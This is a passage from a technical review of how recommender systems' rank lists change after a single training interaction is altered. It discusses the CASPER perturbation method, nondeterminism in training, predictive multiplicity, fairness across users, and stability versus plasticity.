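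By contrast, Betello and colleagues got the largest changes by removing the most recent items, though they removed them from every user's history at once.

### CASPER

Oh and colleagues used the cascading effect to design CASPER, a method for choosing which interaction to change. CASPER treats the training data as a graph in which each interaction is a node. One arrow runs from each interaction to the same user's next interaction, and another runs to the next interaction any user has with the same item. An interaction's cascading score is the number of other interactions reachable from it by following the arrows. CASPER changes the interaction with the highest score.

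Suppose three users, u1, u2 and u3, interact with three items, a, b and c, in the following order.

| Order | Interaction | Same user's next | Same item's next | All reachable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (u1, a) | 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 2 | (u2, b) | 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| 3 | (u3, a) | 5 | none | 5, 6 | 2 |
| 4 | (u1, b) | none | none | none | 0 |
| 5 | (u3, c) | none | 6 | 6 | 1 |
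| 6 | (u2, c) | none | none | none | 0 |

The first interaction connects to the fourth through user u1 and to the third through item a. The third connects to the fifth through user u3, and the fifth connects to the sixth through item c. Because the first interaction reaches these four interactions, CASPER would change it. The sixth interaction is by user u2, who never interacted with item a, so the graph can represent one person's click influencing people who never chose the same item.

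The search for the highest score can be limited to interactions with no incoming arrows, meaning those that are the first for both their user and their item. An interaction at the start of an arrow always scores higher than the one at the end, because it can reach that interaction and everything reachable from it. Each user and each item has at most one interaction with no incoming arrows, so LastFM has at most 980 candidates among its 1.3 million interactions. In the example, only the first two interactions qualify.

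CASPER doesn't use the model's parameters or gradients. According to Oh and colleagues' instructions for the code, the only model detail it needs is the maximum history length. It therefore takes little computation and is easy to apply to different models, but the score is a crude guide to influence. It counts an interaction ten steps away the same as the next one, and it leaves out the shared network weights. Through those weights, a change can affect every later update, even if no arrows connect them. The graph fits JODIE best, since that model passes information from user to item to the next user.

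In a dense dataset, early interactions may also have similar scores. LastFM has well over a thousand plays per user and per song, so paths branch quickly and an early interaction probably reaches almost everything after it. CASPER's choice would then differ little from picking one of the oldest eligible interactions.

### How much disruption CASPER caused

The largest effects were on LatentCross. With one deletion chosen by CASPER, its RBO was as low as 0.666, and with one replacement it was 0.519. Replacement may have more effect because it removes one training signal and adds another. Oh and colleagues report that, of the new items they tried, the least popular one lowered list stability the most. This may be because the gradient for the correct item's embedding is proportional to $1 - p_i$, so it is largest when the model gives that item a very low probability. An unpopular item usually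 has a low probability, and it also has few other interactions to counteract the false one.

CASPER had only a weak effect on the LSTM model, and in one setting a rival method for choosing the perturbation lowered stability more. Still, the LatentCross results show that some single interactions matter far more than a typical one. How bad the worst case is remains unknown, because CASPER ranks interactions by a rule of thumb and nobody retrained the models on every possible edit.

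The results are less alarming as evidence about attacks. CASPER tends to select some of the oldest interactions in the data, but an outsider who creates an account today can only add new ones at the end, where Oh and colleagues found the smallest effects. An attacker would need access to the stored records to alter the first play in a music service's history. This limits CASPER's usefulness for attacks more than for measuring sensitivity.

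However, old records do disappear for ordinary reasons. A service that trains on the last 90 days of data drops its oldest interactions each time it retrains. Deleting an account can also remove records from the start of the data. If the cascading effect occurs on live services, these deletions would fall in the most sensitive part of the training data. Oh and colleagues' experiments don't test this case directly, because a moving window removes many old interactions at once and also adds new ones.

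### How strong the evidence is

Each published score is the average of three repetitions, and the tables give no variances. This matters little for large gaps, such as that between an RBO of 0.519 and one above 0.9, but more for small ones, such as that between random deletions (0.934) and late deletions (0.961) on Foursquare. Random deletions also differ from one another, and three are a very small sample of the roughly 173,000 possible in the Foursquare training data.

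The cascading effect also depends on how the data is ordered. Many training programs shuffle their examples before every pass, so the oldest interaction may appear in any mini-batch. Shuffling would remove the link between an interaction's age and its place in the update order, though an early item would still be in the input for many later examples. The original experiments used time-ordered mini-batches, so they provide little evidence about shuffled training.

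Oh and colleagues' public code includes only the LSTM model, for which CASPER's effect was weak, and its demonstration uses the Wikipedia data. Anyone who wants to check the figure of 0.519 independently has to add LatentCross to the code.

### The larger test of 2024

The closest thing to a replication is the 2024 FINEST paper, in which the same researchers, Oh and colleagues, first measured how models respond to perturbations without any stabilizing treatment. They deleted 0.1% of the training interactions instead of just one interaction, or roughly 1,160 on LastFM and 170 on Foursquare. They kept TiSASRec and the LSTM model and added BERT4Rec, a self-attention model that learns by filling in hidden items in a user's history. The figures below are for these untreated models, averaged over three seeds.

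| Dataset | Model | RBO, random | RBO, CASPER | Jaccard@10, random | Jaccard@10, CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.753 | 0.694 | 0.275 | 0.200 |
| LastFM | BERT4Rec | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| LastFM | LSTM | 0.769 | 0.700 | 0.269 | 0.172 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.354 | 0.357 |
| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.710 | 0.646 | 0.168 | 0.114 |

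These results support the general finding that small changes to the data come with large changes in the lists. A Jaccard@10 between 0.168 and 0.354 means users kept about three to five of their ten recommendations after random deletions. The instability also appears in a large dataset from the games store Steam, with 2.6 million users and 7.8 million interactions, where BERT4Rec's RBO was 0.763 after random perturbations.

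The support for CASPER is much weaker. Its deletions were clearly more disruptive than random ones in three of the six cases. On BERT4Rec they were no more disruptive than random ones with either dataset, and on TiSASRec with Foursquare they were slightly less disruptive. The paper's significance tests compare FINEST with other training methods, so they don't show whether CASPER's advantage in the other three cases could be chance. In both LSTM cases, though, RBO fell by more than 0.06 and Jaccard@10 by about a third.

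BERT4Rec's insensitivity to CASPER is consistent with how the model works. It predicts a hidden item from the items on both sides, so a late interaction can affect the prediction of an earlier one. An early interaction therefore has no wider influence than a late one. The edges in CASPER's graph run only forward in time, so the cascading score leaves out half of the connections in BERT4Rec. The LSTM processes interactions strictly forward, in line with the graph, and it was the model most susceptible to CASPER in this test. In 2022, by contrast, a single CASPER edit had only a weak effect on it.

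In the 2022 experiments, a single random change gave RBO scores mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. Deleting more than a thousand interactions from LastFM gave scores between 0.753 and 0.769, at the low end of that range. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ between the two papers. But if each deletion added separately to the disruption, a thousand deletions should have lowered the scores far more. The results fit the idea that a perturbation of almost any size sets off a drift, and that how far the drift goes depends mainly on the model and its training.

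### What the RBO scores say about the visible page

The 2024 paper reports both RBO and Jaccard@10, which gives a clue to the value of $p$ used for the published scores. After CASPER deletions on Foursquare, the LSTM model's average Jaccard@10 was 0.114, which corresponds to about two shared items out of ten. With $p = 0.9$, two lists that share only two of their top ten items cannot score above about 0.66. They reach that maximum only if the two shared items take the first two places in both lists and the other eight items from each top ten fill places 11 to 18 of the other list.

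The published average RBO is 0.646, which at $p = 0.9$ would require almost every user's lists to follow this improbable pattern. It is much more likely that the software used a $p$ close to 1, or weighted all depths equally, even though the paper recommends 0.9.

The 2022 scores probably came from the same calculation, though this is not certain. With equal weights, that calculation gives unrelated lists a score of about 0.5. If so, LatentCross's 0.519 after a single replacement would mean that the model's new lists had almost nothing to do with the old ones. A score of 0.95 would mean that the catalogue as a whole kept roughly the same order, but the ten items on the user's screen could still have changed. Jaccard@10 measures the overlap in those ten items directly, so the 2024 figures are better evidence about what users would notice, although they come from a larger perturbation.

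### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the single-interaction experiment on a recommender from 2025 or 2026. Several recent papers test related forms of sensitivity, but most change the history given to a trained model, which doesn't show whether changing one user's record alters another user's recommendations.

*Disagreement as Signals* (2026) comes closest to changing a single interaction. A large language model chose one item related to each user's history, and the researchers inserted it and dropped the oldest item to keep the length the same. In a self-attention recommender, the added item could sharply change the weights in a few attention heads (the parallel units that weight past items) and distort the predictions, even though it was plausible. Most heads changed much less.

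Recommenders built on large language models may have an additional weakness because they read the history as text. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) randomly shuffled the histories in a test on video games. Average NDCG@10 stayed close to its original level for the language-model recommender R2Rank, SASRec and BERT4Rec, but R2Rank's performance varied much more. The original order did not always give R2Rank its best result. Here too, average accuracy does not show the underlying changes, though these are changes in accuracy itself, and the paper does not compare whole rank lists.

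Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model, provides another kind of evidence. *SURF* (2026) does this without retraining the original model, by subtracting a constant multiple of a second model's scores from the original scores. The order of relevant items stayed largely intact, with high Finite RBO across several datasets and models. Because the original model's parameters are not retrained, small differences cannot build up in them. If deleting data this way leaves the lists mostly in place while deleting it and retraining does not, much of the disruption may come from the retraining. However, *SURF* tests different models and deletions from those of Oh and colleagues, so it cannot show how much of the disruption retraining causes.

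## Whether the data change or the training process causes the instability

Oh and colleagues changed one interaction and found that every user's rank list changed. They concluded that recommender models are overly sensitive to minor perturbations.

1. The experimenters train a model twice from the same seed, once on the original data and once with one interaction changed.
2. The two models rank the items differently for every user.
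3. If the data had stayed the same, the two models would have been identical.
4. The changed interaction therefore caused the difference.
5. The model is therefore too sensitive to its data.

Step 4 follows from the first three, but step 5 does not follow from step 4. Suppose someone coughs as a friend rolls a die, the friend's hand twitches, and the die lands on two instead of five. The cough caused the two, but a slammed door would also have changed the roll, so the result is not evidence of anything specific to coughs. A changed interaction may work in the same way. If any tiny disturbance changes the course of training, the interaction's content is irrelevant.

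The cause of the instability affects what an operator should do. If the data change is responsible, it helps to find and remove the records that do the most damage. If the training process is responsible, cleaning the data will not stabilize the recommendation lists, because the next round of training will reorder them anyway.

### What a fixed seed controls

Step 3 is less secure than it looks. Oh and colleagues state that they removed all randomness from training, so that two runs on unchanged data would give identical outputs. Setting a seed is not enough to do this. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point out that cuDNN, a widely used library for running neural networks on graphics processors, normally gives slightly different results from run to run because this makes it faster. A seed doesn't control these differences, and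 switching them off slows cuDNN by about 15%. When Summers and Dinneen left them on and held everything else fixed, pairs of image classifiers gave different predictions for 10.5% of test images.

Retraining on unchanged data would show whether any randomness remains, because without it every list should come out the same. Oh and colleagues report no scores for such a run.

Fixing the seed also controls less of the training process when a record is deleted. The sequence of random numbers stays the same, but using it to shuffle 999 records instead of 1,000 usually gives a very different order. Deleting one record can therefore rearrange all the others in a program that shuffles its data. Oh and colleagues trained in time order, which avoids this problem. Replacing a record instead of deleting it avoids the problem in any program.

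### How little it takes to change a trained network

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce a different model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then changed one randomly chosen starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They kept the data, its order and all other random choices the same.

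In one such pair, the models' accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points after three passes through the data. After 500 passes, both were about 90% accurate, but they were still different models. Across 100 models trained with such changes, pairs disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. Varying every random choice at once produced almost the same rate of disagreement, and the result was similar on two of three other tasks.

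| Task | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement with all random choices varied |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Large pictures (ImageNet) | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Next word in a text (Penn Treebank) | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.30% | 0.56% |

The exception is handwritten digits, where the one-bit change had about half the effect. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change did not alter any predictions. Their loss is shaped like a bowl, so training reaches the same lowest point from slightly different starts. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

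In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when during training a disturbance matters. They trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed the copy's weights, and then trained both models on identical batches. At the end of training, they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. A high barrier means the two models settled in separate valleys of the loss.

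Disturbing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth the size of the starting weights produced any barrier.

This short sensitive period may explain why early deletions disrupted recommendation lists more than late ones. If it also lasted 0.5% of training on Foursquare, it would cover about 43 of the roughly 8,500 updates. Changing one of the oldest interactions would affect training within that period, while changing one of the newest would not affect it until around update 170. The timing would then explain the pattern regardless of what the interactions contained. This estimate is rough because Kwok and colleagues did not test recommenders and found that how quickly training becomes stable varies greatly between tasks.

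They also compared disturbances in random directions with disturbances along the gradient of a training batch, which resemble an extra training step. Both produced high barriers at the very start of training, but the direction made more difference later. The content of a changed record might therefore matter little at first and more as training continues.

In the same experiments, Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the two sets of weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. This casts doubt on the usual linear approximation, in which small differences grow at a steady rate and the distance therefore increases exponentially. The growth curves for disturbances of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, which suggests that a larger initial disturbance does not necessarily lead to a larger final difference.

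Summers and Dinneen seem to contradict the idea of a short sensitive period. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random choices differ, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the choices differed from the start. But their random choices kept differing until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once. A changed interaction falls between these two cases because it affects training again in every pass. The two studies also use different measures. Two models with no barrier between them can still give different answers for individual cases, so recommendation lists could change even after the sensitive period.

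### New seeds and missing data in recommenders

Betello and colleagues provide the closest comparison for recommenders. They trained each model twice on the same data with different seeds, and in separate tests removed ten interactions from every user's history while keeping the seed fixed. They report both results for SASRec on MovieLens-1M, their largest film dataset, and for GRU4Rec on check-ins from New York. GRU4Rec reads a history one item at a time. All scores below use the top 20 items.

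| Model and data | Change | Finite RBO | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | New seed | 0.549 | 0.569 |
| | Ten earliest removed | 0.399 | 0.368 |
| | Ten from the middle removed | 0.385 | 0.356 |
| | Ten latest removed | 0.080 | 0.106 |
| GRU4Rec, New York | New seed | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| | Ten earliest removed | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| | Ten from the middle removed | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| | Ten latest removed | 0.089 | 0.062 |

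The new seed changed accuracy by no more than 0.6% in either case, yet it replaced most of GRU4Rec's recommendations. A Jaccard of 0.083 corresponds to about three shared items out of 20. Removing the ten earliest interactions from every history, nearly 11,000 records in all, gave a similarity score of 0.105, close to the 0.110 that the new seed produced on unchanged data, so the low score is weak evidence that the missing data caused the change.

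The missing data may still have had an effect. Two GRU4Rec models share only three recommendations, so their overlap has little room to fall, especially if the shared items are popular places that any reasonable model would recommend. GRU4Rec on this dataset is therefore a poor test of whether missing data matter.

An effect of the data change beyond seed variation is more plausible for SASRec. Removing early interactions lowered its Finite RBO from the seed level of 0.549 to 0.399, and the average number of shared items fell from about 14.5 to 10.8 out of 20. For a change this large, it also clearly mattered which interactions were removed. Removing the latest ten deleted as many records as removing the earliest ten, but left fewer than four shared items and sharply lowered accuracy.

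The gap between 0.549 and 0.399 is weaker evidence. The seed score comes from a single pair of seeds, so another pair might have given a noticeably different result. Removing ten interactions per user also changes the number of training examples, so the fixed seed may have put the remaining examples in a different order. Neither problem could easily explain a fall to 0.080.

### Whether the choice of record matters

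If the content of a single record matters, some records should disrupt the lists much more than others. Oh and colleagues deleted records chosen in seven ways from the Foursquare data, and the results depended on the model.

For the LSTM model, the choice of which record to delete made almost no difference. The average RBO was 0.780 after deleting a random record, 0.788 after an early one, 0.776 after a late one, 0.771 after the one selected by CASPER and 0.773 after the one selected by the influence estimator TracIn. TracIn uses gradients to find the record that did most to reduce the loss during training, so deleting that record should have had an unusually large effect if content mattered. Oh and colleagues put the RBO of two randomly shuffled lists at about 0.5, so all these scores lie a little over halfway from unrelated lists to identical ones.

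Oh and colleagues attribute CASPER's weak effect on the LSTM to the model's limited history length, which stops a change from spreading far. If so, the LSTM's lists should have been more stable than LatentCross's after a random deletion, but they were less stable. The uniform scores are easier to explain if any disturbance leads the LSTM's training to a different result. Randomness left in the software would produce the same pattern.

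LatentCross behaved very differently. Its RBO ranged from 0.96 after a late deletion to 0.67 after the deletion CASPER chose. If every change had the same effect, these scores would be about equal. Oh and colleagues tested early, random and late changes ten times each, and the greater effect of early changes was statistically significant. Deleting more of the interactions CASPER chose, up to eight, increased the disruption roughly in proportion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single small change already has the full effect.

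However, these results could reflect when a record enters training rather than what it contains. Perturbing the record that TracIn ranked as most influential on the loss disrupted LatentCross less than perturbing a random record did, with an RBO of 0.963 versus 0.934.

Replacements provide a better test of content, because experimenters can keep the record's position fixed and vary only the new item. Replacing the item in CASPER's chosen interaction with a random one gave LatentCross an RBO of 0.607, while replacing it with the least popular item gave 0.519. The gap was larger for JODIE (0.669 and 0.523), but at most 0.005 for the LSTM and TiSASRec. The choice of new item therefore seems to matter for two of the four models. Even for those two, the difference may come from the size of the training update, since an unpopular item probably produces a larger gradient.

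### Many models that fit equally well

A change in the data or the training process can alter the recommendation lists without reducing accuracy only if other equally accurate models exist. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2020) studied this condition, which they call predictive multiplicity, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*.

The instability can be severe, as a small example shows. A dataset has 100 points in four groups of 25, and the task is to label each group plus or minus with a linear rule. No linear rule labels all four groups correctly.

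| Group | True label | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each rule misclassifies one group, so all four are 75% accurate, the best any linear rule can do. Yet any two disagree on 50 points, and every point's predicted label depends on which rule is chosen.

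Marx and colleagues measure multiplicity in two ways, both of which compare the best classifier with those whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Discrepancy is the largest share of training points whose predictions would change if one of these classifiers replaced the best one. Ambiguity is the share of training points for which at least one of these classifiers gives a different prediction from the best one.

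$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. On real data about whether defendants were rearrested, allowing one percentage point more error gave a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%.

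Finding these values required an exact search over all linear classifiers. When the researchers instead trained 1,100 models with different settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Retraining a recommender with a few seeds probably also misses many of the lists it could produce.

Accuracy limits how often two-class classifiers can disagree. Wherever two of them disagree, one must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best classifier has error rate $R(h_0)$ and the other's is at most $\varepsilon$ higher, this limit is $2R(h_0) + \varepsilon$. Accuracy does not limit disagreement between rank lists in this way, because most of their order does not affect accuracy.

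Multiplicity explains how recommendation lists can change while accuracy holds, but not whether the data or the training process causes the change. Marx and colleagues found similarly accurate classifiers with conflicting predictions for a fixed dataset, with no randomness in training. These alternatives already exist, and a new seed, a rounding error or a changed interaction may determine which one training reaches.

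### When one person's data changes another's result

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, ask how likely a model's prediction for one person is to change because another person joins or leaves the training data. They consider such a change unfair because the result depends on a chance event, as when an applicant's car loan depends on whether a stranger once applied to the same bank.

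Their first experiment used 13,000 photographs of 1,680 people to train a network that judges whether two faces belong to the same person. They removed one randomly chosen person at a time, for 25 people in all, and controlled the starting weights and the graphics processor's calculations. About 12% of predictions changed, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. In one case, removing a third person lowered the model's confidence that photographs of two different people showed the same person from 0.84 to 0.07. In a second experiment, on predicting income from census data, removing one man changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

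These results are open to the same doubt as the recommender experiments, since removing a person also disturbs training. Some details suggest a general disturbance. The man removed from the census data had little in common with a woman whose prediction changed. In a small two-dimensional example, the boundary between the classes stayed much the same near the removed point but shifted in places far from it. If the content of the missing record were responsible, the largest changes would more likely occur among similar cases.

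A loan decision that depends on a stranger's record is arbitrary, whether the record's content or a slight disturbance to training changed the result. The same fairness complaint applies to a decision that depends on the random seed. Black and Fredrikson acknowledge that the starting weights and the network's design can also change individual results, and they compare these effects with that of removing one person from the training data.

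They also relate their measure to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a training procedure's possible outcomes. One changed record could alter the outcome for every seed without changing how often each outcome occurs across many seeds. The record would then affect which model a particular run produces, but not which recommendations the training procedure tends to produce.

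### The missing control

No published study seems to have compared the effects of one changed interaction, an equally large but meaningless disturbance, and a new random seed on the same recommender. Kwok and colleagues' method of copying and disturbing a network could be adapted to make this comparison.

1. Train the recommender on the original data, then repeat the run unchanged to confirm that the lists are identical.
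2. Replace one interaction and retrain from the same seed.
3. Measure how far the replacement shifts the model's weights at each update where it changes a training example.
4. Retrain on the original data from the same seed, adding a random shift of the same size at those updates.
5. Train on the original data with a new seed.
6. Repeat with many seeds and interactions, and compare each model's lists with those from step 1.

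The random shift has to recur in every training pass because the changed interaction also recurs in every pass. Without the shift, a comparison with a new seed would be hard to interpret, since a new seed changes all the starting weights at once.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The replacement, the random shift and the new seed change the lists equally | Almost any disturbance leads training to an unrelated solution |
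| The replacement and the random shift have equal effects, but a new seed changes the lists more | The content of the interaction does not matter, but the shared starting weights still hold the models together |
| The replacement changes the lists more than the random shift | The content of the interaction matters |

Two further comparisons would help separate the effect of the data change from that of the training process. If the content of the edit matters, users whose histories resemble the edited one should see larger changes in their recommendations than other users. If the edit shifts the range of outcomes, then when every model uses a different seed, a model trained on the edited data should differ more from one trained on the original data than two models trained on the original data differ from each other.

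The main experiment needs 60 training runs: 20 seeds, each with an original model, one replacement and one random shift. Betello and colleagues report an average of 1.5 hours per run, and at that average the experiment would take only 90 hours on one machine. Testing more interactions would take longer. The new-seed comparison needs no extra runs, because the 20 original models already differ in their seeds. Oh and colleagues also repeated their experiments with different seeds, so if they kept the original models' lists, they could calculate the seed-to-seed RBO without training more models.

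## Whether changed lists harm users when accuracy stays the same

Instability changes users' recommendations for reasons unrelated to anything they did. But if next-item accuracy stays the same, the new lists predict users' choices as well as the old ones did, so it is unclear whether anyone is worse off.

### The case for harm

Oh and colleagues (2024) name healthcare, housing and finance as areas where unstable recommendations could do harm. Advice about a treatment, a flat or a pension should depend on the person and the options. If the advice changes because a stranger made one mistaken click, the person has no good reason to follow it and no way to find out why it changed. Black and Fredrikson make the same argument about loans.

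A recommender learns which items go together from what strangers did, so strangers' records must have some influence, which this argument, taken literally, would rule out. A more defensible version is that one record in a million should not make a large difference to someone unconnected with it. Shamir and Lin (2022), who work on recommenders at Google, take a similar position in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*. They accept that new data can change recommendations but expect a small amount of it not to change them much.

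Another argument is based on predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models make different predictions. If one model ranks surgery first and an equally accurate one ranks medication first, their accuracy gives a patient no reason to choose one recommendation over the other. The patient sees only one list and can't tell from it that the other model ranked the treatments differently.

Repeated retraining can also make a service erratic. Shamir and Lin describe someone who searches for jobs, finds two attractive ones, and opens one without saving the other. When they repeat the search later, the list is different and the second job is gone. The problem can grow if the service trains its next model on clicks from the current recommendations, because small differences between two models then lead to different training data. Retraining can also cause problems for developers, since a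 model that did well in a trial may do badly once they retrain it for general use.

Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that drastic changes at the top of a list should reduce satisfaction, because users engage with the top few results several times more than with lower ones and leave if the top results are irrelevant. This shows that the top results matter, but not that changing them does harm, because if accuracy is the same, the new top results are on average as relevant as the old ones.

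One CIKM reviewer of the 2022 paper recommended a weak reject, mainly because the motivation was unclear, and another wanted more real-world applications. A third found the case for keeping whole lists stable convincing. The conference accepted the paper, but the experiments use data on songs, check-ins, forum posts and Wikipedia edits, where a changed list seems least likely to hurt anyone.

### What a swap costs

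Many items in a rank list may be nearly tied, in which case swapping them costs the user almost nothing. A model's own probabilities give a rough estimate of the cost. If $A$ is the old top-K list, $B$ is the new one and $p_i$ is the old model's probability that the user will choose item $i$ next, then

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i \in A \setminus B} p_i - \sum_{j \in B \setminus A} p_j$$

This is how much less likely the page is to contain the user's next choice. The two examples below use a page of ten songs.

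| Change to the page | Jaccard@10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five songs at 1.1% each give way to five at 1.0% | 0.333 | 0.5 percentage points |
| One song at 20% gives way to one at 1.0% | 0.818 | 19 percentage points |

The less stable page is far better for the user. List stability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself, because losing a favourite song lowers it as much as losing a song the listener barely cares about.

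However, the estimate is biased toward the model used to make it. Each model fills its page with the items it scores as most likely to be chosen, so a change is always a loss or a tie by the old model's scores and a gain or a tie by the new model's. If both models have the same Recall@10 on held-out data, neither page is more likely, on average, to contain the user's next choice.

Some users can get worse recommendations even when average accuracy stays the same. Shamir and Lin report that two models with the same average loss can differ by 20% or more in the engagement rate they predict for a single example, and that more training data does not close these gaps. Many list changes may come from items with nearly equal scores trading places, but differences this large are too big to explain that way.

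### A music list and a list of treatments

Suppose a retrained model swaps the tenth and eleventh songs in a ranking, and the listener sees only the top ten. The listener loses one song and gains another with almost the same score. They probably won't notice, and they can skip the new song if they dislike it, so it is hard to see how the swap harms them. The musician who wrote the lost song has a stronger complaint, especially if the song drops off thousands of listeners' pages at once.

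Suppose a system ranks treatments for an illness, and retraining swaps the first two. Their scores may be close, but the swap can still matter because a patient usually can't try many treatments quickly, and some choices are irreversible. The order matters more if the doctor treats the first item as a recommendation.

In medicine, near-equal scores are weaker evidence that two recommendations are about equally good for the user. A next-item model trained on medical records predicts which treatments doctors prescribed, not which ones made patients better. Two treatments that doctors prescribe equally often could have very different results, so swapping one for the other could matter a great deal to the patient even if the scores and accuracy stay the same.

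If the two treatments are equally good, swapping them does no harm on average, but either order is misleading because it implies a preference that the data do not support. Showing them as tied, as some set-valued rankings do, would be more honest. Making the model stable would not fix this, because every patient would then get the same arbitrary order. If the worse treatment happened to be listed first, it would be first for all of them. Shamir and Lin similarly worry that starting each new model from the parameters of the last can tie a service to a solution that performs badly.

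Consistency still has some value in medicine. Two similar patients who see the same doctor a week apart should not get different advice just because engineers retrained the model in between, and a patient may want to look up an option again. *Supporting Finding and Re-Finding*, a work on personalized search, uses the example of a cancer patient who repeats a search for treatments. She may want to learn about new treatments and also review what she found earlier about her own, so a good list would have to include both.

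### Users whom the model predicts poorly

Instability affects some users more than others. Oh and colleagues (2022) sorted users by average MRR and compared the top 20%, the bottom 20% and everyone in between. On Foursquare, LatentCross's top-ten lists were less stable for the bottom group than for the top group, whichever method chose the interaction to delete. CASPER's deletions disrupted the lists more than the other methods' did in all three groups. On LastFM, CASPER's deletions also disrupted the bottom group's lists more than the top group's.

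The 2024 study found the same with BERT4Rec on LastFM after CASPER deletions. Oh and colleagues put the relative difference in stability between the top and bottom groups at 143%. If this means that the top group's score was 143% higher, it almost certainly refers to Jaccard@10. RBO cannot exceed 1, so the bottom group's RBO would be at most 0.41, which is probably below what unrelated lists would score in that paper. Jaccard@10 averaged 0.316 over all users, so if the middle group scored halfway between the other two, users in the bottom group kept about three of their ten recommendations and those in the top group about six.

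Oh and colleagues call this a fairness concern because users who get the least accurate recommendations also get the least stable ones. The 2024 paper adds that some demographic groups may suffer more than others. That is possible, but these comparisons grouped users by recommendation accuracy, not by age, sex or income.

Retraining may reorder lists more for users whose preferences the model predicts poorly simply because their items' scores are closer together. Two items swap places only if retraining changes the difference between their scores by more than the original difference. Suppose it changes such differences by up to 0.05. A user whose top three items score 5.0, 4.2 and 3.1 keeps the same order, while one whose top three score 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00 may get any order. Scores tend to be this close when the model predicts a user's preferences poorly.

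Repetition could add to the gap on LastFM, where the average listener has more plays than the catalogue has songs. If someone replays a few favourites, almost any model will put those songs at the top of their list, which makes the list both accurate and stable.

A researcher could test the flat-score explanation by comparing low- and high-accuracy users whose tenth and eleventh items are equally far apart in score. If the difference in stability disappears, flat scores account for it. Otherwise, retraining must disturb the model more for users it predicts badly. Neither study seems to report this comparison.

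Even if flat scores explain the whole gap, they can have two causes. One user may enjoy any of fifty jazz albums equally and lose nothing when the model reorders them. Another may have strong tastes, but the scores are close because the model has too little information to learn them. Retraining gives this second user a different set of poor recommendations. The main harm to them is low accuracy, which existed before the perturbation and would persist if the list stayed fixed. The evidence so far therefore shows that instability is unequal, but not that it does these users additional harm.

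### Stability and plasticity

A recommender also has to change when users' tastes do. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, treat this as a trade-off between retaining old patterns (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity). They suggest that news and social media may need more plasticity, and music and books more stability.

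Their method splits a dataset into an earlier period and a later one. They pick half of the items in the later period at random and give each a new label, so that the model treats them as items it has never seen. One model trains on the earlier period only, and a second trains on both. Testing each model on held-out data from each period gives four accuracy scores. If $S_{m,d}$ is the score of model $m$ on period $d$, then

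$$\text{stability} = 1 - (S_{1,1} - S_{2,1}), \qquad \text{plasticity} = S_{2,2} - S_{1,2}$$

Stability is 1 if retraining leaves accuracy on the old period unchanged, and lower if accuracy falls. Plasticity is how much retraining improves accuracy on the new period.

Lavoura and colleagues tried this on five-star book reviews by 1,488 GoodReads users, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. They measured how often the held-out book appeared in a user's top 20. The three algorithms were user-based KNN, which recommends what similar users liked; BPRMF, which learns a list of numbers for each user and each book; and NeuMF, which uses a neural network to combine such lists. None of them is a sequential recommender.

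| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| User-based KNN | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| BPRMF | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF | 1.008 | 0.276 |

KNN kept old patterns best and learned new ones least, which fits a trade-off between the two, but the evidence is weak. Each user has one test book per period, so BPRMF's stability of 0.989 means about 16 fewer hits among 1,488 users, and NeuMF's 1.008 means about 12 more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

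Two of the three algorithms also got better at predicting 2013 after training on 2014, which is why their scores exceed 1. Lavoura and colleagues had expected the new data to make these predictions worse. One possible reason for the improvement is that the second model was trained on data from after the period it is tested on, a problem they acknowledge. The plasticity scores have a different weakness, because part of the gain comes from learning that the new labels exist. The first model cannot recommend a book whose label did not exist when it was trained. These books were only relabelled, so readers' tastes did not change.

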